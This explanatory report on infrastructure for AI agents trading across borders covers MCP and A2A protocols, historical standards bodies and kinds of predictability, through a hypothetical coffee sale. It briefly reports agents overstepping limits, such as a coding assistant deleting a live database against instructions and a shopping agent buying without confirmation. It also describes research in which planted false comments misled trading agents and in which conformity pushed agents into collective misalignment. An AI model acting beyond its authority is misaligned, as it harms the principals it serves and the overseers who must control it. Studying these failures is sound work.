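# Cross-Border AI Coordination Infrastructure and the Idea of Predictable AI at Civilisation Scale

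## What is cross-border AI coordination infrastructure, and what would "predictable" mean?

Cross-border AI coordination infrastructure is the technical systems, standards, laws and institutions that would let AI agents from different companies and countries deal with each other dependably. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world rather than only answering users. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) give the example of OpenAI's Operator, which can compare products in a web browser and buy them. They also note that agents, unlike ordinary software, can work from incomplete instructions. Some of the infrastructure exists, mostly as young protocols, but predictable coordination among agents across a whole civilisation remains an aspiration.

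"Cross-border AI coordination infrastructure" covers several separate projects and proposals. On the technical side, de Santana and Cortiz (2026), in *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack*, describe two umbrella projects and six general-purpose protocols, and say this fragmentation makes it hard for developers even to begin. Researchers at the China Internet Network Information Center propose their own design in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026). The trade publication Forkast describes a ten-point framework for cooperation between states that covers digital identity, open standards and cross-border data, and matches a Chinese technical specification. Knight, in *The global AI dialogue must build infrastructure, not just consensus*, uses "infrastructure" differently, to mean networks through which governments learn from each other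 and an independent capacity to test AI systems. Some writers call the goal an "agentic web". *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) recommends caution with that phrase, and predicts that agents that use and provide services under explicit governance will arrive sooner than fully autonomous machine commerce.

### A coffee sale

In a hypothetical trade, a Kenyan exporter's AI agent offers a container of green coffee to a German roaster's agent. The roaster's agent runs on an American company's model and pays through a Singapore-based network.

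The exporter and the roaster are the principals, the parties on whose behalf the agents act. Each grants its agent limited authority, which is called delegation. The roaster's agent, for example, may spend up to €150,000 on Kenyan arabica for delivery before March. Agents can also delegate to other agents, as when the exporter's agent hands the freight booking to a shipping company's agent. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, insist that the human remains the principal however much the software does.

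The two agents can't communicate without a protocol, a set of rules for the form and order of their messages. A standard is a published specification that many parties agree to follow, by choice or because a law requires it, and many protocols never become standards.

Interoperability can be technical or regulatory. Technical interoperability means that systems from different makers can exchange messages and act on them correctly. Regulatory interoperability means that one product or certificate can satisfy the rules of several countries, even if their laws differ. One way to achieve this is mutual recognition, in which countries agree to accept each other's tests or certificates. The coffee agents could exchange messages correctly even if German rules did not recognise the exporter's certificate. The paperwork could also be valid in both countries but unreadable by the agents' software.

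Different people work on policy interoperability and technical interoperability. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* covers both regional rule-making in Asia and the Pacific and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which more than 50 technology partners support. Knight observes that talk of policy interoperability is increasingly common but talk of technical interoperability is not, which is probably true of diplomatic meetings but not of engineering firms.

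For the sale to go through, five things must go right:

1. The agents find each other. The roaster's agent needs a directory that leads to real coffee sellers. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), a proposal for an open agent network, lists what a bad directory might return instead: an imitation, a stale copy or an address that nobody has reviewed.
2. Each agent proves its authority. Komaitis and Chowdhury list what the other side must be able to ask: which agent is acting, for whom, with whose authorisation, to do what, for how long, and whether anyone can revoke the permission.
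3. They agree terms. Both must read "320 bags, loaded at Mombasa" the same way, and both must know at what point an offer binds.
4. The payment arrives. The right sum has to cross the Singapore network, and only for a purchase that matches what the roaster authorised.
5. Somebody can settle a dispute. If the coffee arrives mouldy, or the agent has bought two containers, people must be able to reconstruct events, find a person or company that answers for them, and work out which country's law applies.

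### Changing the agent or building around it

A developer can try to improve an AI agent itself through training, better prompts or cleaner training data. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions and contrast them with agent infrastructure, the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents deal with each other, with people and with institutions. They compare system-level interventions to driver training, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras.

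Their argument rests mostly on this comparison. A driver's skill alone does not settle who goes first at a junction, and it offers no protection against a stranger who never took lessons. Similarly, the German roaster can buy the best-behaved agent on the market and still know nothing about the agent in Nairobi. Infrastructure can also reinforce training. For example, a certification system could warn agents against dealing with counterparties that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without encryption.

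Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by three functions. Attribution ties actions and information to particular agents, users or other actors, interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with others, and response covers detecting and remedying harmful actions.

| Function | Kind of infrastructure | Use in the coffee sale |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding: links an agent or its actions to a legal person | Ties the order to the roaster |
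| Attribution | Certification: makes, checks and withdraws claims about an agent | Assures the exporter that a human reviews large orders |
| Attribution | Agent IDs: identify one running copy of an agent | Tell the roaster's agent apart from others on the same model |
| Interaction | Agent channels: separate agent traffic from other traffic | Let the payment network suspend agents but not human customers |
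| Interaction | Oversight layers: let someone step in | Hold an unusual order until the roaster approves it |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Carries offers and counter-offers |
| Interaction | Commitment devices: enforce promises | Keep the money in escrow until the coffee is on board |
| Response | Incident reporting | Alerts others to a fake buyer |
| Response | Rollbacks: void or undo actions | Reverse a duplicate payment |

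These tools differ in how much they depend on other people. Chan and colleagues point out that an oversight layer or a rollback helps its owner even if hardly anyone else has one, whereas an agent ID is useless until the other side recognises it. The roaster could therefore install approval checks on its own, but it would need Kenyan cooperation for an agent ID that works in Nairobi. The hardest cross-border problems involve tools that need this kind of cooperation.

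Chan and colleagues exclude laws and regulatory action from their concept of agent infrastructure, which they call "a platform for policies and norms". Identity binding can prove that the roaster stands behind an order, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss on mouldy coffee. Coordination across borders also needs laws and other rules, and bodies that can agree on them, so the wider subject includes law and diplomacy.

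### Four meanings of "predictable"

Predictability, in the broad sense, is how well others can foresee what an agent or a population of agents will do and how badly it can fail. The term covers at least four properties, and an agent can have any of them without the others.

One is repeatability: the same request gives the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured it by running agents built on 15 models five times on each task. The score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words. Some variation would remain, because rounding in parallel computation and server load can both change an answer. Repeatability was low for every model, including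 ones from mid-2026.

The formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that fails five times out of five, because it measures repeatability, not whether the agent's actions are correct or permitted. An agent that always rounds its order up past the roaster's limit is entirely repeatable.

Staying within authority is a separate property. Rabanser and colleagues recount cases in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent can also stay within its authority and still be erratic. Suppose the roaster's agent pays €6.10 a kilo on Monday but would have paid €6.60 for the same lot on Tuesday. Both prices are within its mandate, but the exporter could not have predicted either.

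A principal may care less about either of these than about whether failures stay limited and traceable. Rabanser and colleagues score the severity of violations separately from their frequency, and they exclude safety from their overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the properties to test. An erratic agent with a €500 cap and a complete log will fail often, but its losses will be limited and visible, whereas a steadier agent with no cap might fail once in ten thousand orders and empty the account. A log is only part of traceability, though. Komaitis and Chowdhury warn that in long chains of agents and platforms, "attribution may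 survive technically while accountability disappears in practice".

(Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "predictability" for something narrower, namely whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. That helps a user decide when to check the work, so it mostly serves to contain failures.)

Collective stability, finally, belongs to a population and to no single agent in it: the combined behaviour of many agents does not lurch or spiral. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why tests of individual agents miss it. They split each agent's action into a part that pushes a market price towards its true value and a stray remainder. With *N* agents, the variance of the average remainder is

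(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The left-hand term shrinks as the crowd grows, because independent errors cancel. The right-hand term does not contain *N*, so no crowd is large enough to remove it. From the responses of seven language models to 64 trading scenarios, Ross and colleagues put this floor at 0.010, against 0.021 for a single model. Even an unlimited number of such agents would only about halve the variance.

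Correlation does no harm while the shared information is good. In a simulated market, prices followed true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent, in every round, eight comments falsely claiming that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline. This was a harsh test, because all the comments made the same false claim and told agents to trade on it. Newer models have also since surpassed the three tested. The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it would occur in real markets.

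The same thing could happen to coffee if a thousand roasters' agents ran on the same American model and all read one false report of frost in Brazil. Each would buy early and the price would jump, even though every agent stayed within its spending limit, had a clean log and would do the same thing if run again.

Stability does not guarantee good behaviour either, because a population of agents can be predictably misaligned. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that social pressure can push individually aligned agents, which each act on human values when alone, into a collective misaligned state that persists. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes work in which changing the order of interaction substantially altered group decisions, even though the models and prompts stayed the same. It also cautions that no study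 of this kind has established that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default".

### What "civilisation scale" adds

The coffee sale involves two agents and touches four countries. Chopra's *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents* estimates that today's internet handles around 100 million requests per second across 200 million websites, on infrastructure designed for human-scale interaction. It argues that agents lack the cognitive limits that restrict how many others a person can coordinate with.

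As traffic grows, it involves more jurisdictions. Writers from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, argue in Just Security that online agents' actions and harms cross borders so easily that states can hardly manage them at national level alone. In the discussions behind *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, participants noted that cross-border cloud services already strain national regulation. If countries recognised each other's agent certificates only in pairs, the four countries in the coffee sale would need six agreements, and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528.

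Civilisation scale also means more industries, which differ widely in how much error they can tolerate. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* points out that a directory's permission to list manufacturing agents should not automatically extend to medical or financial ones. Findings from one industry also can't be assumed to hold in another. Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether the correlation they found in trading appears elsewhere.

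Nobody would own all of the infrastructure. A company can impose one protocol on its own agents, but separate organisations have to be persuaded to adopt one. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, takes the internet as evidence that this can work, since it reached the whole world with different bodies responsible for different functions and none in charge of everything. The internet also shows the drawback of this arrangement. Chan and colleagues recall that in 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube at home sent out faulty routing information and brought the site down worldwide. The routing system let any network claim a path to any other without proof. A version that can verify these claims exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

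Nobody could switch off the whole system. The American company could cut off the roaster's account, and the Singapore network could suspend payments by agents, but an agent on its owner's computer has no intermediary to watch or stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* concludes that governance cannot yet deal with the system-level risks that arise when different actors' agents interact. If the false frost report set off a buying spree, a German regulator might order German firms to halt their agents, but agents in Nairobi, Singapore and São Paulo would go on trading.

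## How were earlier technologies made to work across borders?

Telegraph services, computer engineers, airlines and banks have all faced some version of the coffee traders' problem, and they solved it through different kinds of institution. States wrote the rules for telegraphy and aviation by treaty, engineers wrote the internet's rules themselves, and banks set up a company that they own jointly.

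### The telegraph

In the 1850s, a telegram had to stop at the border, where someone translated it into the next country's system before sending it on, according to the International Telecommunication Union's (ITU) overview of its history. Regional treaties helped, but one message could still fall under several slightly inconsistent sets of rules. Napoleon III therefore invited governments to Paris, where twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention on 17 May 1865. The convention created the International Telegraph Union, which later became the ITU.

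Technical delegates, mostly the heads of national telegraph services, met sixteen times to draft the 1865 telegraph agreement. According to ITU's *The 1865 International Telegraph Conference*, they replaced local charges with a single rate for almost every country, listed all cross-border tariffs in French francs, and required Morse code and Morse instruments. Governments joined because telegrams would become cheaper and simpler to send. Denmark signed alongside Prussia and Austria, which had defeated it in a war the year before. Britain stayed out because private companies ran its lines, though the delegates expected those companies to follow the rules anyway. The union had little need for inspectors because other operators would not understand anyone who used a different code.

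The old problem returned with radio. In 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, sailing home from the United States, tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a courtesy message. The American shore station refused it because the ship's radio was of a different type and nationality. Germany called a conference, and in 1906 a new convention required shore stations to accept messages from ships regardless of their radio equipment.

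War did more damage to international telegraphy, and no convention could repair it. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables in the First World War, and in 1917 it intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German message, on cables it controlled. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) concludes that a system designed only for cooperative conditions becomes a liability when trust breaks down. The International Telegraph Union did not hold another international meeting until 1925, but it survived and now has 194 member states.

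### The internet, and the official standard that lost

For about fifteen years, most governments expected computers to communicate through a set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In 1977, British industry representatives proposed the project to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), hoping to reduce the dominance of IBM and the telephone monopolies. Its rival was TCP/IP, a pair of protocols developed by researchers working for ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

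European governments backed OSI, and in 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers from August 1990. OSI still failed, and IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the project, attributes this largely to the project's openness. Any interested party could take part, and every proposal had to pass through four formal stages. Computer engineers wanted to send each packet of data independently, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a connection first, as for a phone call. The committees never settled the argument and put both options into the standard, which made it bigger and more complicated. Companies then had to buy the standards from ISO on paper, one copy at a time.

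TCP/IP was free and already worked. ARPA paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, and on 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, got a standing ovation in 1989 for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

People who were there still disagree about why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI. Landweber (2015), in *Untold Internet*, blames cumbersome committees and says that countries outside the United States wasted billions of dollars. Chiappa (2013), in a mailing-list thread on *OSI*, thinks such accounts overstate the role of process, because TCP/IP already had more users and people prefer to join the bigger network. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) gives more credit to start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that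 needed to connect their computers immediately. A message quoted by Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, summarises the historian Andrew Russell's view that OSI was in one sense the more open project, since the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy.

These explanations are compatible. Working software attracted users, who attracted more users while the committees were still meeting. But TCP/IP had a mandate too, so its success doesn't show that voluntary standards beat compulsory ones. ARPA could disconnect anyone who ignored its order, and it had software ready for them to use. The Commerce Department, by contrast, was telling agencies to adopt standards, some of which, Landweber notes, were never fully implemented.

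The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has maintained the internet's core protocols since 1986, kept the preference for working software. Anyone can submit a draft, and groups proceed by "rough consensus and running code", a phrase that *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* traces to the engineer David Clark in 1992. A full Internet Standard needs at least two independent implementations that work together, according to the Internet Governance Forum. The IETF counted 8,590 participants and 138 active working groups in 2025. Participation is open but uneven. About three-quarters of respondents to its community survey came from Europe and North America, and 3.2% came from Africa.

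No one enforces internet protocols. A company that implements one incorrectly finds out when its products fail to connect. This catches errors effectively but gives companies no reason to upgrade. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) defined a new version of the internet protocol, IPv6, in the 1990s because addresses were running out. In 2013 IPv6 carried about 1% of traffic. Network operators had meanwhile stretched the old supply of addresses by letting many devices share one.

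Internet domain names need tight coordination because two directories could send the same name to different places. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, coordinates the top level of the naming system and the allocation of blocks of addresses. The US government gave up its oversight role in 2016. Companies that sell domain names accept ICANN's contracts because a name outside the shared directory is almost useless. ICANN can terminate the contract of a company that breaks the rules. In 2018, the contracts' requirement that sellers publish domain owners' contact details conflicted with European privacy law. ICANN hurriedly allowed sellers to hide the details, and investigators lost an easy way to find out who was behind a website.

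### Civil aviation

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, every state has "complete and exclusive" sovereignty over its airspace, so an airline that flies abroad needs foreign governments to accept its aircraft and crew. Article 33 requires each state to recognise other states' airworthiness certificates and pilot licences if the requirements for them meet a common minimum. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets that minimum, so its members do not need thousands of pairwise agreements. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years to adopt.

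A state may depart from a standard it finds impractical, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO at once so that foreign airlines know what to expect. This flexibility makes agreement much easier to reach, but the notices have to be prompt and clear. In 2013 ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)* called the situation "far from satisfactory". Many states had no procedure for identifying their own differences and fell behind on the frequent amendments. In some cases ICAO took an average of 22 months to publish the differences it received.

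ICAO also had no way to verify that states supervised their airlines properly, so it began by assessing states that volunteered. ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits* reports that 67 assessments in two years confirmed that poor supervision was a worldwide problem. In January 1999 audits became compulsory, under an agreement that no state could modify. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains that auditors work through standard questions about a country's laws, inspectors and procedures, and that each failed question lowers the country's score. At first only the assessed state saw the results. ICAO then shared summaries with all members, and later put some on its public website.

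The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits national aviation regulators. It can't ground an airline, but the European Union and the United States restrict airlines from countries whose oversight they judge inadequate, so a bad result can be expensive. Even so, ICAO put the average score for 2025 at only 69%, more than 25 years after the first compulsory audits. Regulators scored among their lowest on fixing safety problems they had already identified. Flying is still very safe, with 85 accidents on 38 million commercial flights that year, though better aircraft and training must account for much of that.

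### Payments and company identifiers

According to Swift, 239 banks from 15 countries founded it as a cooperative in 1973 to carry their payment instructions in place of telex, a network of teleprinters. They wanted something faster and more secure. According to EncycloReader, they also feared that a single American bank's system would come to control the flow of payments. The founders struggled with national differences, and SRI's *Banking guidelines for SWIFT* describes how the research institute helped them reach consensus. The service connected 518 institutions in 22 countries when it opened in 1977, according to Swift's *Our story*, and now connects more than 11,000.

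Swift carries payment messages between banks but does not move the money itself. Its computers automatically check the form of each message, but a correctly formed message can still be fraudulent. In February 2016 thieves who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's systems sent valid Swift instructions for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion. Most of the payments failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines. Swift responded with compulsory security controls, and its members must now attest each year that they comply.

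Politics has also split the network. European law forced Swift, a Belgian company, to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012 and several Russian ones in 2022. By then Russia had built its own messaging system.

Swift could deliver a payment instruction without anyone knowing how the companies behind it were related. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, banks and regulators struggled to add up what its many subsidiaries owed, partly because different databases identified the same company in different ways. In response, the G20 governments backed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies one legal entity everywhere. Approved issuers check an applicant's details against official registers and recheck them each year. A foundation set up in 2014 manages the system under a committee of regulators, and more than two million entities have a code.

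Most holders of a legal entity identifier (LEI) got one because they had to. From January 2018, European rules barred investment firms from trading on behalf of a client that was eligible for an LEI but did not have one. So many clients were unprepared that regulators allowed a further six months. Renewal remains a weak point, because a company that stops paying the annual fee keeps its code while its record goes out of date.

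### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Parties joined readily when they gained directly, as telegraph services did from more traffic and banks did from faster payments. Much of the benefit of a legal entity identifier (LEI) goes to regulators and counterparties, so governments had to require it. Agent infrastructure probably divides the same way. The Kenyan exporter gains at once from a message format that German buyers' agents can read, but gains less from an identifier that makes the exporter easier to sue. Shared message formats could spread without much official help, while identifiers may need a law or a payment network that rejects agents without one. A dominant company may also profit from incompatibility, as the maker of the 1902 shore station's equipment presumably hoped to.

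A narrow remit helped rivals to cooperate. The signatories of the 1865 telegraph convention promised not to interfere in matters beyond the international telegraph service, and the LEI system records who a company is and who owns it, without judging its conduct. A body that only registered AI agents or maintained a message format could have a similarly narrow remit, but one that certified agents' behaviour as acceptable could not, because countries disagree about what is acceptable. ICAO manages a wide remit by leaving supervision to national regulators and making their certificates valid abroad. Tech Policy Press found in October 2025 that AI certification schemes were multiplying without mutual recognition agreements.

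Cheap checks are much harder to reproduce. A computer can tell whether an agent's order is in the right format and carries a valid signature, but the Bangladesh theft would have passed both tests. Checking conduct takes repeated trials. Suppose the exporter wants 95% confidence that the roaster's agent exceeds its authority in fewer than one order in 10,000. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent trials is

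(1 − *p*)^*n*

which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. That means 30,000 trials without a single violation. They would also have to resemble the orders that the agent will really meet, including ones designed to trick it.

A model update can make those results obsolete immediately, which is the biggest difference from the earlier cases. Morse code stayed the same for decades, and the IETF never alters a numbered specification after publishing it. In 2013 ICAO's Council proposed that no annex should change more than once a calendar year, because national regulators could not keep up. AI developers release new models several times a year, and a company that rents its agent's model may not control when that model changes.

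The timing of a standard seems to matter less than whether the technology already works and will remain stable. Faveri and colleagues argue that AI standards should come early, before incompatible systems become entrenched, and they cite the 1865 convention as a success. But OSI also came early, without the same success. The Paris delegates standardised equipment that operators were already using, whereas the OSI committees tried to design a complete system before much of it existed.

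An agent's full behaviour fails that test because, unlike the fields of a payment message, the acceptable ways to negotiate for coffee can't all be listed in advance. An agent that needed such a list would be of little use. A standard could instead set a required result, such as never exceeding the principal's limit. ICAO has moved towards such standards, and its 2013 paper found that they added to states' difficulty in interpreting the rules.

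The parts around the agent can be much more stable. The version of the Internet Protocol from 1981 still carries much of the world's traffic, although almost every application that uses it has changed. The form of an order, the record of who authorised it and a spending cap that the payment network enforces could also stay the same while the roaster changes models every few months. The cap would hold even if the new model had never been tested, but it would not stop the agent from spending the whole €150,000 on poor-quality coffee.

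## How do agents built by different companies exchange work?

Agents from different companies can exchange work through two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and Google released A2A in April 2025, but the same foundation now hosts both.

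Before MCP, each model company had its own format for calling tools, and each supplier of tools and data had its own interface, according to *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Connecting 50 kinds of agent to 200 services would take 10,000 connectors if each pair needed its own, but a shared protocol reduces that to 250, one for each kind of agent and each service.

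Exchanging work has four layers: finding a suitable partner, getting access to the tools and data the job needs, sending messages the partner can read, and tracking the task until it ends.

### Finding an agent

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a short file that lists its name, its skills, the addresses where other agents can reach it and how they must log in. The file sits at the same path on every website, so software can find it from the agent's domain alone. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the card lists the addresses in order of preference, each with a protocol version. The visiting agent takes the first one it can use. If it can't use any of them, the connection fails, which is safer than having the agent guess.

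A roaster that has never heard of the exporter cannot use the fixed path to find it. A2A has no standard directory, so a company with many agents must build or buy one, as Ghumare notes. The protocol also does not define what skills mean. A skill is a name with some tags and examples. In practice, a language model judges whether "green coffee export" covers a small lot of organic arabica, or a developer writes a table of matches by hand. The exporter writes its own card, and Ghumare compares the examples in it to product copy.

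### Reaching tools and data

An MCP server is a program that gives agents access to something, such as a stock database. It can offer tools, which perform actions, resources, which supply data, and prompts, which are ready-made templates. The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. According to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026), every request carries:

- the protocol version
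- the name and version of the software making the request
- the optional features that this software supports
- the operation, such as calling a tool, and the tool's name
- the arguments, such as the type of coffee to look up.

Earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol opened with a handshake and then kept a session going, so the server had to keep track of each connected client. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both. Any copy of a server can now answer any request, which makes it much easier to add machines when traffic rises. If a job takes several calls, the server issues a reference, like an order number, and the agent sends it back with each later call.

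When a tool needs an answer from a person before it can continue, the server returns a request for input, and the agent's software repeats the original call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm costs and to check before it runs a query that would delete data. For slow jobs, an optional extension called Tasks lets the software check back later.

The operation and the tool's name are also sent in a header outside the message body, so a company's gateway, the checkpoint its traffic passes through, can apply rules without reading the body. The roaster, for example, could let its agent look up stock but block it from paying invoices.

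### Handing over a task

A2A is designed for agents that can't see each other's internal workings. The roaster's agent never sees the exporter's model, memory, tools or plans. It sees the card, the messages, a task and whatever the task produces, called an artifact in A2A.

A message consists of parts, and each part holds text, a file, a link or structured data. The agent that receives it can reply at once or open a task. A task has an identifier, a second identifier that groups it with related tasks, a state, a history and any artifacts. Its state begins as "submitted" and changes to "working". The task can pause if the agent needs more information or fresh authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. After that it accepts no more messages, and further work requires a new task.

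Ghumare describes three ways for the client, the agent that asked for the work, to follow a task's progress. The client can ask repeatedly, which works even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming traffic. It can hold a connection open and receive updates as they happen. Or it can give the other agent an address to send updates to, which suits jobs that take hours. The client can also ask to cancel, but the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee that this will work, since the task may already have finished.

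### Who runs the protocols, and who uses them

Both protocols, MCP and A2A, belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which started in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation first, and A2A followed in August 2026. By October the foundation had 305 member organisations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

MCP is spreading very quickly. Anthropic counted more than 700 million monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits in November 2026, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*). Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated systems repeatedly download the same kit. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) has a figure closer to actual use. It reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many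 tool calls in August as in January, but doesn't give the January number. One company's data may be more informative. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, says in its July release notes that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

The evidence for A2A is thinner. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports support from over 150 organisations, about the same figure as the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) gave in April. Support can mean anything from a logo on a web page to daily traffic. The clearest named example is Huawei, whose phone assistant uses A2A to pass jobs to agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way, so that people can start messages and calls through them. These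 agents come from different companies, but they interact on one phone, where the manufacturer sets the conditions. The foundation also mentions supply chains and finance without naming a deployment in either. These figures don't show that A2A is often used for sales between strangers' agents in different countries, which is a harder case.

Neither protocol has yet been stable for as long as the Internet Protocol. The July version of MCP broke software that relied on sessions. A2A 1.0, which its developers froze in March 2026, broke every program written to read the previous version, and the kit for JavaScript, a common programming language, took another four months to support it. A2A treats a request without a version number as one from the old version. MCP's maintainers have since promised at least twelve months' notice before they remove a feature, which is short for an importer that may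 expect its ordering system to last ten years.

### The coffee order, message by message

Suppose that the roaster's agent already has the exporter's web address. A simplified order could go like this:

| Layer | What the roaster's agent sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (MCP) | A call to the roaster's own "stock level" tool, with the argument "Kenyan arabica" | 1,900 kg left |
| Discovery (A2A) | A request for the exporter's agent card | Skill: "sell green coffee"; an address; version 1.0; login required |
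| Messages (A2A) | The order below | Task 417, "submitted" |
| Tracking (A2A) | A request for the state of task 417 | "Input required": the roaster's customs number |
| Messages (A2A) | The number, marked "task 417" | "Working" |
| Tracking (A2A) | Another request for the state of task 417 | "Completed", with a sales confirmation as the artifact |

The order itself is one message with one part:

```json
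{
  "messageId": "m-1",
  "parts": [{ "data": {
    "item": "Kenyan arabica, grade AA",
    "quantity": 320,
    "unit": "bag",
    "price_per_kg": 6.10,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "place": "Mombasa",
    "delivery_by": "2027-02-28"
  }}]
}
```

While task 417 is "working", the exporter's agent probably also uses MCP to check its own warehouse system. The roaster's agent doesn't see this lookup. The agents need other systems alongside A2A to prove that they are authorised to make this deal and to handle the payment.

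### Valid messages, different deals

A2A fixes the outer fields of that order, "messageId", "parts" and "data". The two companies decide what goes inside "data", so they can still disagree about what they have bought and sold even after a program confirms that the message is valid.

The two agents may assume different bag sizes. International coffee statistics use 60 kg bags, while Kenya's coffee auction quotes prices per 50 kg. If the roaster's agent assumes 60 kg, it expects 19,200 kg for €117,120. If the exporter's agent assumes 50 kg, it will ship 16,000 kg for €97,600. Both totals are below the roaster's €150,000 limit, so a spending cap would not reveal the mistake.

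The delivery date is worse because both readings of it are normal. Under the common trade term "free on board", the seller delivers when the coffee is on the ship at the named port, so the exporter can load the container in Mombasa on 28 February and be on time. The roaster, who wanted the coffee in Germany before March, will wait several more weeks while it is at sea.

Agents can also misread whether an order has been accepted. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for developers, defines "submitted" as "successfully submitted and acknowledged". A careless agent could mistake that acknowledgement for acceptance, when it only means that the request arrived. "Completed" is ambiguous too. It means that the exporter's agent has finished its task successfully, but the task may have been to sell the coffee or only to record an order for a human to approve. The roaster could end up without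 coffee if its agent stops looking for other sellers at that point and the human then rejects the order.

Traders met these problems long before AI and wrote standard codes for units and delivery terms. Companies can add such codes to A2A through extensions to the basic protocol. But an extension works only if both parties have adopted it, and messages about coffee need different fields from messages about hospital supplies or freight. Companies around the world can therefore adopt the same message format well before they share a vocabulary.

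Unlike older ordering software, language models can detect that "bag" is vague and request clarification through A2A's "input required" state. But an agent may miss the ambiguity and proceed without asking. A simple precaution is for the buyer's agent to restate the deal in terms that would expose a difference, such as "19,200 kg in total, arriving in Hamburg by 28 February", and to treat nothing as agreed until the seller confirms that version. This would catch all the errors above except the last, which needs a rule about what counts as acceptance.

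### Crossing into another organisation's network

Inside one company, a single administrator can issue every agent's identity, set its permissions and keep the logs. The roaster's administrator cannot do this in Nairobi. Yong Cui of Tsinghua University proposes using gateways to join separately run networks, which he calls domains, while each domain stays in charge of its own agents. His proposal, *Cross-Domain Interoperability Framework for AI Agent Collaboration* (2026), is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format used by the IETF.

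The two companies would first find each other through a discovery service, then exchange descriptions of their agents and policies, and finally agree terms and swap signed certificates. An agent from one company could then operate in the other's domain. To place its buying agent with the exporter, the roaster's domain would send a request and give the agent credentials. The exporter's domain would check the request against its own policies and register the agent locally. Either side could end the arrangement at any time.

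Under federated identity, the exporter trusts the roaster to identify its own agents and doesn't issue them new identities. Each agent has a name within its own company, a globally unique name, and temporary names for particular sessions.

Agents also negotiate abilities through the gateway. The seller's agent returns its requirements and limits, the gateway checks that the two sides are compatible, and the agents then settle quality, cost and timing. Cui's sample agent description includes an accuracy of 0.92 but has no field for the test that produced the number, so a buyer could not compare that figure with another agent's 0.95.

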